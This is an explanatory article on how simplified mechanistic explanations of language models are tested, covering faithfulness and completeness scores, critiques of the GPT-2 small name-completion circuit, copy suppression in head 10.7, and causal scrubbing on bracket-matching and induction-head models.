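# The faithfulness of simplified mechanistic explanations of language models

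## Why every explanation is smaller than the model, and how its fit is scored

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. For a language model, a program that predicts how a text continues, this usually produces a mechanistic explanation, which is an account of which internal parts caused an output and what each part computes. These explanations are far smaller than the models because any part of a model can affect any output, but a person can follow an account of a few dozen parts at most. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains how GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019, picks the right name to finish a sentence. The explanation contains 26 components, or 1.1% of the model's pairs of component and text position. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic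 Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automates part of this work. On a task that involves comparing years, its program kept 68 of the 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small.

Experiments are needed to test whether explanations this short are true of the model, and understanding those experiments requires some idea of how the model is built.

### Inside a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and begins by converting each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. From then on every position in the text has a running vector of its own, which researchers call the residual stream. The model's layers do not overwrite this vector. Each component calculates something from the current contents of the stream and adds the result, so that by the last layer the stream is a sum:

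final stream = token embedding + outputs of all attention layers + outputs of all MLP layers

Here the embedding is the vector the token started with. The sum already simplifies the model slightly, because it leaves out a rescaling step that researchers usually fold into the neighbouring calculations.

Attention heads carry information between positions. A head computes a weight for the current position and each earlier one, uses these weights to mix the information stored at those positions, and adds the result to the stream. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of units, called neurons, passes them through a nonlinear function and adds the result back to the stream. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), attention heads mostly route information, while MLP layers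 often transform it or supply stored facts. At the end, the model converts the stream at the last position into one number for each token in its vocabulary, called the token's logit. The higher the logit, the more probable the token. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP layer.

Because the stream is a sum, researchers can treat each component's output as a separate contribution and draw the model as a computational graph. The nodes are the model's parts, and an edge is the influence of one part on another. An early head's output stays in the stream, so an edge can run from a component to any later one, not just to the next layer. This is partly why such a small model has so many edges. Researchers choose how finely to divide the model. A node may be a whole layer, a head, a single neuron, or a feature, meaning a direction or unit in the model's activity that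 tends to respond to one recognisable concept. Barez and colleagues note that graphs of features can grow so large that researchers must prune or cluster them before anyone can understand them.

A circuit is a subgraph that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) write that a circuit "is alleged to" implement the behaviour.

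### Ablation and patching

The basic test of such a claim is ablation, which means replacing the activity of some part of the model with another value and seeing how the output changes. The simplest value is zero, but zero has no special meaning inside the network, and later components may depend on a part's average activity as a kind of constant. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results, so they instead used each part's average activity over a reference set of similar sentences. This mean ablation removes information that varies across the set, such as which name the sentence contains, but keeps information that is constant, such as the fact that a name belongs there.

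A more targeted method, activation patching, replaces a part's activity with its activity on one other input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the output of, say, one MLP layer, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and replaces that layer's output with the saved one. If the logit for "Paris" rises and the logit for "Rome" falls, the layer carries information about which landmark the sentence concerns. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would instead locate the parts that represent the language of the prompt. Either way, the method detects only parts that respond to the difference between the two prompts. It misses a part that registers "this is a statement about a place", because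 that part behaves the same on both landmark prompts.

The replacement value therefore partly determines which task the circuit explains. Miller and colleagues demonstrated this on a tiny transformer compiled from a short known program, which let them read off the correct circuit. At each position, the program outputs the proportion of characters so far that are an "x". One edge in the model supplies only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Patching that edge from another input changes nothing, which excludes it from the circuit, but zeroing it destroys the positions, which includes it. Earlier work had judged three automatic search methods, all based on patching, against the circuit that zeroing requires, and all three had appeared to fall short. All three were perfect when judged against the circuit that patching requires.

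### Omitting, grouping and simplifying

Researchers turn a full graph into a readable account by omitting parts, grouping several parts under one label, and describing parts as simpler than they are, often all at once. Wang and colleagues restricted their explanation to attention heads and omitted the MLP layers, although the model could no longer do the task when they knocked out every MLP layer after the first. They also grouped their 26 heads into seven classes, so a diagram can show one box for several heads, which hides any differences among them. Someone who finds a neuron that responds to the word "blue" may oversimplify by calling it the blue neuron. Individual neurons often respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, in which case the label covers only one of the things the neuron does.

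The standard scores depend only on which nodes and edges the researchers kept or omitted, so swapping all the labels in the diagram would not change the scores.

### The faithfulness and completeness scores

Both scores start from a number, m, that measures how strongly the model shows the behaviour. A common choice is the logit difference: the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a particular wrong one. Researchers average m over a set of prompts under four conditions. M is the intact model. C is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated. C̄ is the reverse, with the circuit ablated and the rest left alone, and ∅ is the model with every node ablated. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, then define:

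faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness(C) = (m(C̄) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

The faithfulness score is the share of the behaviour that the circuit retains on its own, and its ideal value is 1. The completeness score is the share that remains without the circuit. Its ideal value is 0, so a low completeness score confusingly means that the circuit is complete. Barez and colleagues instead use "completeness" for the share of a behaviour that the identified parts explain, so a high score is better.

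Neither ratio has to stay between 0 and 1. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) point out in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that faithfulness rises above 1 when the circuit outperforms the whole model, and drops below 0 when the circuit does worse than the ablated baseline. A value above 1 is possible because some components reduce the model's preference for the right answer, so a circuit that omits them can favour that answer more strongly than the model does.

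### Two routes to one answer

Suppose that only two routes in a model, A and B, contribute to the answer, and that either can produce it alone. The intact model scores 4.0 and the fully ablated model scores 0. A researcher finds route A, ablates everything else, and the score is still 4.0. Faithfulness is (4.0 − 0) / (4.0 − 0) = 1, and the researcher reports that A produces the answer. Then someone removes only A, and the model still scores 3.6 because of route B. The completeness value is 3.6 / 4.0 = 0.9, where 0 is ideal and 1 would mean that removing A made no difference. The researcher's explanation is therefore badly incomplete despite its perfect faithfulness score, because it omits B.

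| Proposed circuit | m, circuit alone | m, circuit removed | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 3.6 | 1 | 0.9 |
| A and B | 4.0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The whole model | 4.0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The example follows one that Wang and colleagues used to argue that faithfulness is not enough. Real models contain such arrangements, including backup heads that take over when researchers ablate the usual ones. The backup heads usually compensate only partly, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which they made up for about 70% of the loss.

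Wang and colleagues' definition of completeness is stricter than the ratio. It requires that, for any subset K of the circuit, the circuit and the full model still perform alike after K is removed from both. In the example, if K is all of A, the circuit is empty and scores 0 while the model scores 3.6, and this gap reveals the missing route. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so researchers can only sample them. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, follow earlier work in removing the circuit as a whole, on the grounds that too small a sample makes the result unreliable. This takes little compute, but it checks only the K equal to the whole circuit and can miss a discrepancy that appears only when part of the circuit is removed.

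The removal test has another gap, which Chen and colleagues describe in terms of logic gates. Routes A and B form an OR gate because either is enough. Suppose instead that the answer requires both inputs, P and Q, as in an AND gate. Removing P alone brings the score to 0, so a "circuit" consisting only of P gets the ideal completeness value even though P alone produces nothing and its faithfulness is also 0. Researchers need to measure both faithfulness and completeness because a search for the smallest faithful circuit will drop one branch of an OR gate, and a search for the smallest complete circuit will drop an input of an AND gate.

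The direction of patching matters for the same reason. Most search methods insert activity from an altered prompt into a run on the original prompt and keep the parts whose replacement breaks the behaviour. This finds every input of an AND gate but at most part of an OR gate, because replacing one branch does little while the other still works. Patching from the original prompt into a run on the altered one shows what is enough to restore the behaviour. This finds both branches of an OR gate but has trouble with an AND gate. Because most methods patch in the first direction, a published circuit is more likely to lack an alternative route than a necessary step.

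Adding B to the circuit repairs both scores, but so does adding the entire model, as the last row of the table shows. Miller and colleagues remark that the whole network is trivially optimal on both criteria. What rules it out is minimality, the requirement that every part of the circuit be needed. In the version of Wang and colleagues, F stands for the average logit difference, and for each node v there must be some set K of other circuit nodes for which

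|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

is large. The set K is there because of redundancy. With B in place, removing A takes the score only from 4.0 to 3.6, and A looks nearly idle. Remove B first, and removing A takes it from 4.0 to 0. Many researchers make no claim to minimality at all, Heimersheim and Nanda observe; they show that a set of parts is enough, without showing that it is the smallest such set. Small size also competes with fit. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at the same time, and put the typical share of behavioural variance it explains at 60–80%.

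### Four questions for any explanation

A reader can ask four questions about any mechanistic explanation. Do the parts it names produce the behaviour on their own? Does it include everything that contributes to the behaviour? Does the model take the steps the explanation describes? On which inputs does the explanation hold?

The faithfulness score is evidence about whether the parts in an explanation are sufficient, and the completeness score about whether any are missing. Neither can establish that the explanation follows the same steps as the model, as an experiment by Rai and colleagues shows. They ran a circuit-finding method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, using prompts that were half addition ("10 + 50 =") and half questions about which object is in which box. The method returned one circuit, which scored 0.92 for faithfulness on addition, the same as a circuit found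 on addition alone, and 0.70 on the boxes. But the model does the two tasks differently. The addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. Of the edges in the combined circuit, 28% also occurred in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the box circuit. Reading the combined circuit as one procedure would therefore have been wrong, despite its high faithfulness score. To test the steps themselves, researchers have to intervene on an intermediate value that the explanation predicts and check that the output changes accordingly.

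Every score is also an average over particular prompts. Two prompts with faithfulness 1.6 and 0.4 average to a perfect 1, though the circuit matches the model on neither. Miller and colleagues found a milder form of this in the name-completion circuit, which matches the model on average but does not match it on many individual sentences. A circuit also may not carry over to prompts that differ only in form. Rai and colleagues varied four standard tasks, for instance by adding a third person to the sentence or changing active to passive, and tested whether the circuit for one variant was still faithful on another. Both circuits transferred in 43 of 136 pairs of variants, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. On the box questions, a circuit they found in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using prompts about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on such prompts but 0.27 on prompts about the eighth.

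## The name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so Wang and colleagues called the task indirect object identification. They generated test sentences from 15 templates and 100 English first names, with the names in either order. Across 100,000 sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Miller and colleagues describe the circuit behind this behaviour as the most studied in the literature on language models, so there is an unusually long record of how the explanation fared after publication.

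### Three steps and 26 heads

The proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. Identify all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs twice (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

Wang and colleagues found the heads that carry this out by working backwards from the output with a method they call path patching. They took a head's activity on a sentence with three unrelated names and inserted it into the run on the original sentence, but only along the direct routes from that head to a chosen target. All other heads kept their original activity. When the target was the logits, only a few heads in the last layers made a large difference. They then made those heads the next target and continued back towards the input in the same way.

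| Class | Heads | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about each token to the position after it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", find the first one and pass on its position |
| Induction | 4 | Do the same job with the help of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
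| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Raise the logit of a name when the name movers are ablated |

The conference abstract gives 28 heads in seven classes, but the paper itself lists 26.

The evidence for these roles is strongest near the output. On average, the name movers place 0.59 of their attention on the right name. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name, and looked for that name among the five highest logits. They found it more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The evidence for the early heads is weaker. For lack of time, the researchers skipped several checks on the duplicate token and induction heads. They also did not investigate why the output of induction heads, which normally help to continue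 a repeated sequence, would work as a pointer to a position in this circuit.

The S-inhibition heads received a more demanding test, an intervention on an intermediate value. These heads could steer the name movers away from "John" by passing on the name itself or by passing on where it first occurred. The researchers separated the two signals by patching in activity from altered sentences. When the altered sentence kept the positions but used random names, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. When it kept the repeated name but swapped the positions of the two names in the first clause, the difference fell to −0.99, so the model now preferred the wrong name. A simple formula fits all six combinations they tried, with an average error of 7% of the original score:

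logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

Each signal is 1 when correct and −1 when inverted, and the name signal is 0 when the name is random. Position counts for more than twice as much as the name. The experiment supports step 2 of the algorithm, but the step's wording needs correcting, because the model mostly avoids a position in the sentence and only partly avoids the name "John".

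If the model relies on repetition to rule out a name, repeating the right name should make it favor the wrong one more often. When the researchers put a middle sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the introduction of the two names and John's gift, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the middle sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%. The prediction held, though Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these sentences without the circuit. The result also shows a limit of the three-step account. Both names now occur twice, so the algorithm would have no name left to output, yet the model still ranks the right one higher about three times in four. The S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary", and the explanation does not cover this behavior. The original test sentences never contain a second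 "Mary".

### Where the circuit failed its own test

Mean-ablating everything outside the circuit lowered the average logit difference by 0.46 from the full model's 3.56, so the circuit recovers 87% of the logit difference. A smaller version with 13 heads, half as many, leaves out the backup heads, the negative heads and a few others. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, which makes it more faithful than the complete circuit by this measure.

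Wang and colleagues then tested completeness, which requires the circuit and the model to perform alike after the same set of heads, K, is removed from both. The 26-head circuit stayed close to the model when K was a random set or a whole class of heads, but the 13-head version did not. A greedy search, which built K one head at a time to make the gap between circuit and model as large as possible, found gaps of up to 3.09. This is coincidentally also 87% of the original logit difference, but here a higher percentage means a worse result. The gaps found by this search were about as large for the 26-head circuit as for the 13-head one. One of the sets that produced a large gap contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. Because the sets mixed classes, the researchers could not tell what the circuit was missing.

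Every head passed the minimality test, some only narrowly. A head passes if there is some set K of other heads such that, once K is removed, removing the head also changes the score. The smallest changes were about 1% of the original score. Two backup heads passed because removing them lowered the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41 after the name movers and negative heads had been removed. With the other two name movers absent, removing name mover 9.6 (layer 9, head 6, counting from zero) raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11. It passed because the test counts a change in either direction.

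### Backup heads and gates

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by accident. They ablated all three name movers at once to make sure they had not overlooked any copies, and the logit difference dropped by only 5%. Other heads had changed their behaviour to compensate, which researchers call self-repair. The backup class consists of the eight heads outside the other classes whose contribution after the ablation exceeded 2%, a cut-off the researchers admit was arbitrary. Only four of these "backup name movers" behave like name movers. Of the other four, two attend equally to both names, one favours "John" in the first clause, and one attends to the second "John" and writes negatively.

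Self-repair undermines the most natural way to measure a part's importance, which is to remove it and see what happens. The name movers supply most of the answer in the intact model, yet removing them lowers performance by only 5%. Removing a spare head while the name movers still work can also have little effect. A researcher who tests the heads one by one may therefore discard both kinds.

Chen and colleagues analyse such cases using AND, OR and ADDER gates. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes its own share, so each removal reduces the effect further. To sort a real model's edges, they search for the circuit twice, first by patching altered activity into a normal run, then by patching normal activity into an altered run. Edges that only the first search finds belong to AND gates, edges that only the second finds belong to OR gates, and edges that both find belong to ADDER gates.

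Researchers checked the classification into AND, OR and ADDER gates on name completion in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges into the same component and measuring how much the model's output probabilities changed. For AND gates, removing one edge had about as much effect as removing two. For OR gates, removing one edge had little effect. For ADDER gates, removing two edges had clearly more effect than removing one. Both the smallest faithful circuit and the smallest complete one therefore need every ADDER edge. Search methods that use gradients to estimate all the effects at once, which researchers favour for large models because they are fast, found no OR edges when they patched in the usual direction.

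The labels depend on the two searches returning roughly the same number of edges. If one returns many more, some ADDER edges will appear only in that search and be mislabeled as AND or OR edges. A gate also describes only what the model can still do after components are removed. "Mary's logit rises if either the name movers or the backup heads are present" is a reasonable OR gate, but it omits that the backup heads contribute little to this rise while the name movers are intact.

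This asymmetry is the starting point of Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*. They compare it to a standard puzzle about causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, so a simple before-and-after comparison gives her throw no effect. The usual remedy is to hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit. In a language model, the equivalent is to patch some heads while pinning later components, called witnesses, to the values they had in the normal run:

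ordinary effect = Y(M normal) − Y(M patched)

effect with witnesses = Y(M normal, W normal) − Y(M patched, W held at normal)

Here Y is the logit difference, M is the set of heads under test and W is the set of witnesses. The ordinary measure gave the backup heads in GPT-2 small a higher score (0.74) than the main heads, the name movers (0.14). With witnesses, averaged over many choices of W, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backup heads 0.60.

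There are too many possible sets of heads and witnesses to test, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues trained a program, JuntaLearner, to learn which sets are worth testing. It starts with large sets, where joint effects show up, and moves to smaller ones that separate the members. They compared it with earlier ranking methods on five tasks in three models, the largest being Llama-3.1-8B. One of their measures, "kill", is 1 minus the completeness score defined earlier. Another, "net", subtracts the average damage that removing the circuit does to other tasks, since a head may matter for name completion because it matters for almost everything. JuntaLearner beat the gradient-based methods on both measures and did at least as well as patching each head separately. However, the researchers introduced both measures along with JuntaLearner, and the benefit of the witnesses themselves varied by model,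 partly because patching heads in sets already reveals many of the same interactions.

### How far the 87% depends on the ablation

Suppose a researcher accepts the 26 heads and wants only to repeat the faithfulness measurement. Miller and colleagues identify six choices that such a measurement involves:

- how finely to divide the model;
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths;
- which replacement value to use;
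- whether to ablate at all token positions or only at those the explanation specifies;
- whether to destroy the signal in a normal run or restore it in an altered one;
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else.

They surveyed seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same choices.

Miller and colleagues varied three parts of the ablation method used to test the name-completion circuit. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as particular edges at particular token positions, but tested it by ablating whole nodes. Ablating edges gave substantially higher faithfulness scores. Replacing activity with values from one other sentence, rather than an average over many, gave lower scores, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at every token position also lowered the score. Across the combinations, scores ranged from below 0% to above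 100%. Ablating edges at specific positions, which best matches the original hypothesis, gave a median well over 100%. In a summary of the work, Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is much less faithful than reported.

The 87% figure also depends on the order of the arithmetic. It comes from averaging the logit differences across sentences, then dividing the circuit's average by the model's. Suppose the model scores 4 and 1 on two sentences and the circuit scores 3 and 1.5. Dividing the averages gives 2.25 / 2.5 = 90%, but averaging the two percentages, 75% and 150%, gives 112.5%. Averaging percentages produced substantially higher figures on the real circuit as well, and a few sentences reached tens of thousands of percent, as can happen when the model's logit difference is close to zero. The score also rose with the number of sentences used to calculate the mean activity, and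 it was consistently higher for one order of the names than for the other.

Alexandre Variengien, a co-author of the original paper, met the same problem when he tested the circuit with causal scrubbing, a stricter method that replaces activity along whole paths. His results differed from the 87%, which he attributed to that strictness and to the greater damage done by swapping in activity from single sentences. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which the circuit and the model differ most. They found that the circuit failed to behave like the model even on some ordinary sentences from the name-completion task.

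The ablations test different things, so researchers should not treat one as correct and discard the other results. Under mean ablation the circuit only has to choose between the names, but under zero ablation it must also include the parts that signal that a name should come next, as Miller and colleagues point out. On this view, a claim such as "these 26 heads perform the task" is incomplete until the researcher specifies what the rest of the model was allowed to contribute. This does not excuse every discrepancy, because the choice between nodes and edges should follow from how the circuit was described, and in the original test it did not.

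### Comparing circuits with chance

A percentage is also hard to judge without knowing what an arbitrary circuit would score. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) replaced the scores with statistical tests and applied three strict tests to six published circuits.

To pass the equivalence test, the circuit must outperform the full model on about half of random inputs, with anything from 40% to 60% accepted. For the independence test, the researchers remove the circuit and check whether the performance of the remaining model still varies with that of the intact model. If it does, some relevant information lies outside the circuit. For the minimality test, they add random paths to the circuit and measure how much removing an edge from one of these paths affects performance. They then compare the effect of removing each of the circuit's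 own edges with this benchmark.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion of x's (compiled) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Reversing a sequence (compiled) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Name completion | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Comparing years | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The two circuits that passed all three tests came from transformers that researchers had compiled from known programs. The induction and Python circuits are small and come from toy models. Both circuits from GPT-2 small failed all three tests.

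These are strict standards. A circuit that kept 87% of the behaviour on every sentence would fail the equivalence test, because it would always score below the model. The minimality test removes one edge at a time from an otherwise intact circuit, so a useful edge may fail because other edges compensate for its removal. Redundancy may also explain why Shi and colleagues could delete about 20% of the edges in the name-completion circuit, and about half of those in the year-comparison circuit, with little loss of faithfulness. Passes are uncertain too, since they did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real failure.

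The GPT-2 circuits did well on a less strict test, in which Shi and colleagues compared each circuit with 100 random ones. Both were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model, so the name-completion circuit, whatever its gaps, is far from an arbitrary selection of parts. In the removal tests, ablating the GPT-2 circuits by patching in activity from altered sentences did more damage than ablating the complete model in the same way. This did not happen when the researchers set the activity to zero instead. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge it by.

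### A negative head with a wider job

Even when a circuit contains the right parts, their labels can be wrong or too narrow. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 are called negative name movers because they attend to the correct name and lower its logit. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads reduce the loss from wrong answers during training by making the model less confident.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examined head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found that its function is not specific to names. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because the word has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and reduces its logit, which helps the model predict "war". In name completion, the name movers copy "Mary" towards the output, and head 10.7 suppresses it as it would any other copied word. Copying is usually a crude guess, but here it gives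 the right answer, so the head lowers the correct name's logit. The suppression is too weak to change the model's top prediction.

The researchers supported this account with evidence from the model's weights as well as its behaviour. They calculated the head's output after attending to each token in the vocabulary, and for 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose logits the head reduced most. They also calculated which token the head would attend to when the model was predicting a given token, and in 95.7% of cases it was the same one.

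To measure how much of the head this explains, they removed everything the account leaves out. At each position they kept the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and from that output they kept only the part that lowers the logit of the token in question. They then compared the shift in the model's output probabilities with the shift from ablating the head's direct effect altogether:

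effect explained = 1 − (shift with only copy suppression kept) / (shift with the head ablated)

The result was 76.9%, or 88.1% on the predictions where the head matters most. Unlike the faithfulness score, this measure tests a description of what the head does, and it uses general text instead of 15 templates. McDougall and colleagues do not explain when the head acts strongly or weakly, and they note that their idealised calculation of its attention does not fully match its real behaviour. Copy suppression also does not rule out the older guess about hedging. Removing the direct effect of head 10.7 changes GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, and McDougall and colleagues list reducing overconfidence as one possible reason such heads form.

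The reinterpretation also accounts for part of the self-repair. When a researcher ablates the name movers, the negative heads have less copying to suppress, so they stop pushing "Mary" down. McDougall and colleagues found that the two negative heads supplied 39% of the total increase in later heads' contributions after the ablation. A good part of the apparent self-repair therefore comes from reduced suppression rather than from spare heads taking over the copying.

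The backup heads respond differently. They attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it and more once the copying stops, and they raise its logit instead of lowering it. When McDougall and colleagues passed on the change in the name movers' output without the component that directly raises the logit of "Mary", most of the backup heads compensated about as much as they did with it included. Some other information in the name movers' output must control them, but the experiments did not identify it.

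## Induction heads and bracket matching: testing what each part is said to do

The work on head 10.7 tested a description of what one head does. Most explanations describe what every part does, but the faithfulness score doesn't test those descriptions. In 2022, Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed a general way to test them in *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The test is based on the idea that if a part only registers whether some condition holds, its activity on one input should be interchangeable with its activity on any other input with the same answer.

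### How the test works

The researcher first writes the hypothesis as a small graph, in which each node corresponds to a part of the model. Redwood Research gives the example of a model that takes three numbers. Part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second, and part D combines the two results with "or". Part C and the third number are irrelevant.

This hypothesis permits two kinds of swap. When the model runs on (5, 6, 7), the researcher may replace A's activity with its activity on (8, 0, 4), because the first number exceeds 3 in both inputs. The researcher may also replace the activity of C, which supposedly doesn't matter, with its activity on any input.

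A program then makes all the permitted kinds of swap at once. It picks a reference input, starts at the model's output and works backwards. For each part, it draws a random input that should be equivalent under the hypothesis, then does the same for the parts that feed into that one. A single run can combine activity from dozens of inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform as well as before.

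Researchers measure performance by the loss, which is low when the model gives the right answer a high probability. For the bracket experiments below, the score is:

loss recovered = (L shuffled − L scrubbed) / (L shuffled − L intact)

L scrubbed is the loss after the swaps, and L shuffled is the loss after randomly reassigning the model's answers to other inputs. A score of 100% means the swaps left the average loss unchanged. Like the faithfulness score, it can exceed 100% or fall below 0%.

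The test checks only whether a part groups inputs the same way the diagram does. If A signalled "no" whenever the diagram has "yes", the hypothesis would still pass.

Redwood's researchers swap in activity from real inputs because they are testing the claim that a part carries no relevant information, not that the model could do without it. Their example is a component with a backup, like the name movers in GPT-2 small. Setting the component to zero makes it look idle because the backup takes over. If it is instead given its activity from another input, the model keeps using it but gets the wrong information, and performance drops.

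### A swap on the string (())

The first application was to a three-layer transformer with two heads per layer, which classifies strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. It is right 99.99% of the time on random strings. The researchers believed it reads from right to left and tracks the nesting depth, adding 1 for each ")" and subtracting 1 for each "(". A string is balanced if the depth never falls below zero and ends at zero, with equal numbers of "(" and ")".

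In the simplest version of the hypothesis, heads 1.0 and 2.0 check for equal numbers and head 2.1 checks that the depth never falls below zero. Suppose the reference input is (()) and the program draws these replacements:

| Part | Supposed check | Activity taken from | Why the swap is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1.0 | Equal numbers |() | Two of each |
| Head 2.0 | Equal numbers | )(() | Two of each |
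| Head 2.1 | Depth never below zero |)) | Depths 1, 2, 3, 2 |
| Everything else | Nothing relevant | ((() | Any string will do |

None of the replacement activity comes from (()) itself, but all three checks should give the same results as they would for that string, so the model should still answer "balanced". However, the replacement activity for head 2.0 comes from )((), which can't be balanced because it starts with ")". The head responds to this as well as to the counts, so its replacement activity pushes the model towards "unbalanced".

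This version recovered 88% of the loss. The researchers then changed the description of heads 1.0 and 2.0 to "equal numbers, and the first bracket opens", which rules out the swap with )((. The score rose to 93%, and the loss on balanced strings fell from 1.31 to 0.65. Without the second experiment, the researchers would have had little reason to suspect the first description, because a condition can score well if it usually agrees with the one the model uses.

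### What further detail cost

The 93% hypothesis leaves open how the heads obtain their information. The researchers added an account of this for each kind of head:

| Hypothesis | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Equal numbers; depth never below zero | 88% |
| The same, with a check that the first bracket opens | 93% |
| Adds that heads 1.0 and 2.0 rely on head 0.0, which measures the proportion of opening brackets | 88% |
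| Adds instead that head 2.1 reads a separate depth check at each position | 77% |
| The same, with a corrected account of what head 0.0 measures | 84% |
| Both accounts together, with the correction | 72% |

A more detailed explanation permits more swaps, so it exposes more errors. The depth check is especially fragile because a sign of failure at any one position can make head 2.1 signal an unbalanced string, and the program draws up to 40 positions from different strings. The correction from 77% to 84% came from recognising that head 0.0 attends mostly to the current bracket and those after it, but also slightly to earlier ones.

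The final 72%, which corresponds to a loss of 1.22, is worse than a program could do without reading the string. Only 26% of the strings are balanced, so a program that always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of about 0.57, or 87% on the same scale. Redwood's researchers later acknowledged that they should have included this comparison. They still consider the result meaningful, because the swaps leave the model very confident and confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. The scrubbed model was right 82% of the time, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced".

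### From 35% to 89% on induction heads

If a text has mentioned "Dursley" and now reads "Mrs. Durs", an induction head helps the model predict "ley". In the usual account, a previous-token head in the first layer marks the earlier "ley" with the token before it, "urs". At the second "urs", an induction head in the next layer attends to a position with that mark and copies the token there.

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, by the Redwood team, tests this account in a language model with two attention layers, eight heads in each, and no MLP layers. A head sets its attention weights by comparing a query from the current position with a key from each earlier one, and it copies information called the value from the positions it attends to. In its simple form, the account is that the induction heads' queries and values come straight from the token embeddings, and their keys come only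 from the previous-token head. The team kept this information and replaced everything else on those paths with information from an unrelated text.

The induction-head scores use a different scale from the bracket scores. Running the induction heads entirely on unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and each score is the share of this 0.053 increase that a hypothesis recovers.

| Hypothesis | Query only | Key only | Value only | All together |
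|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain story | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. Adds the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Leaves four first-layer heads intact for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. Replaces this with a simple description of three of them, for queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
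| 5. Adds exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The first refinement produced the largest gain, 27 points. Many first-layer heads attend partly to the current token, which changes how that token is represented in a predictable way, and the induction heads depend on the changed representation. Allowing three tokens added 14 points. The researchers had suspected that the match is stronger when more than one token agrees, as "D" and "urs" both do in "Dursley".

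Leaving the previous-token head and three others intact added another 15 points. Those three mostly attend to every copy of the current token, so an average attention pattern describes them badly. But leaving a head intact doesn't explain it, so in the fourth refinement the researchers described the three heads as if they attended only to the current token. This gives nearly the same result in the first layer, because all copies of a token have the same embedding there. The result for the queries fell by only one point. The result for the keys fell back to 91%, because the previous-token head was again described only by its average pattern.

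The last refinement recovered part of that loss by sorting positions into typical and atypical ones, which raised the total from 86% to 89%. The previous-token head often attends elsewhere around certain quotation marks, after "a" or "an", and at a full stop or the word "to". The researchers call the two-way split clearly somewhat wrong, because the atypical cases differ from one another.

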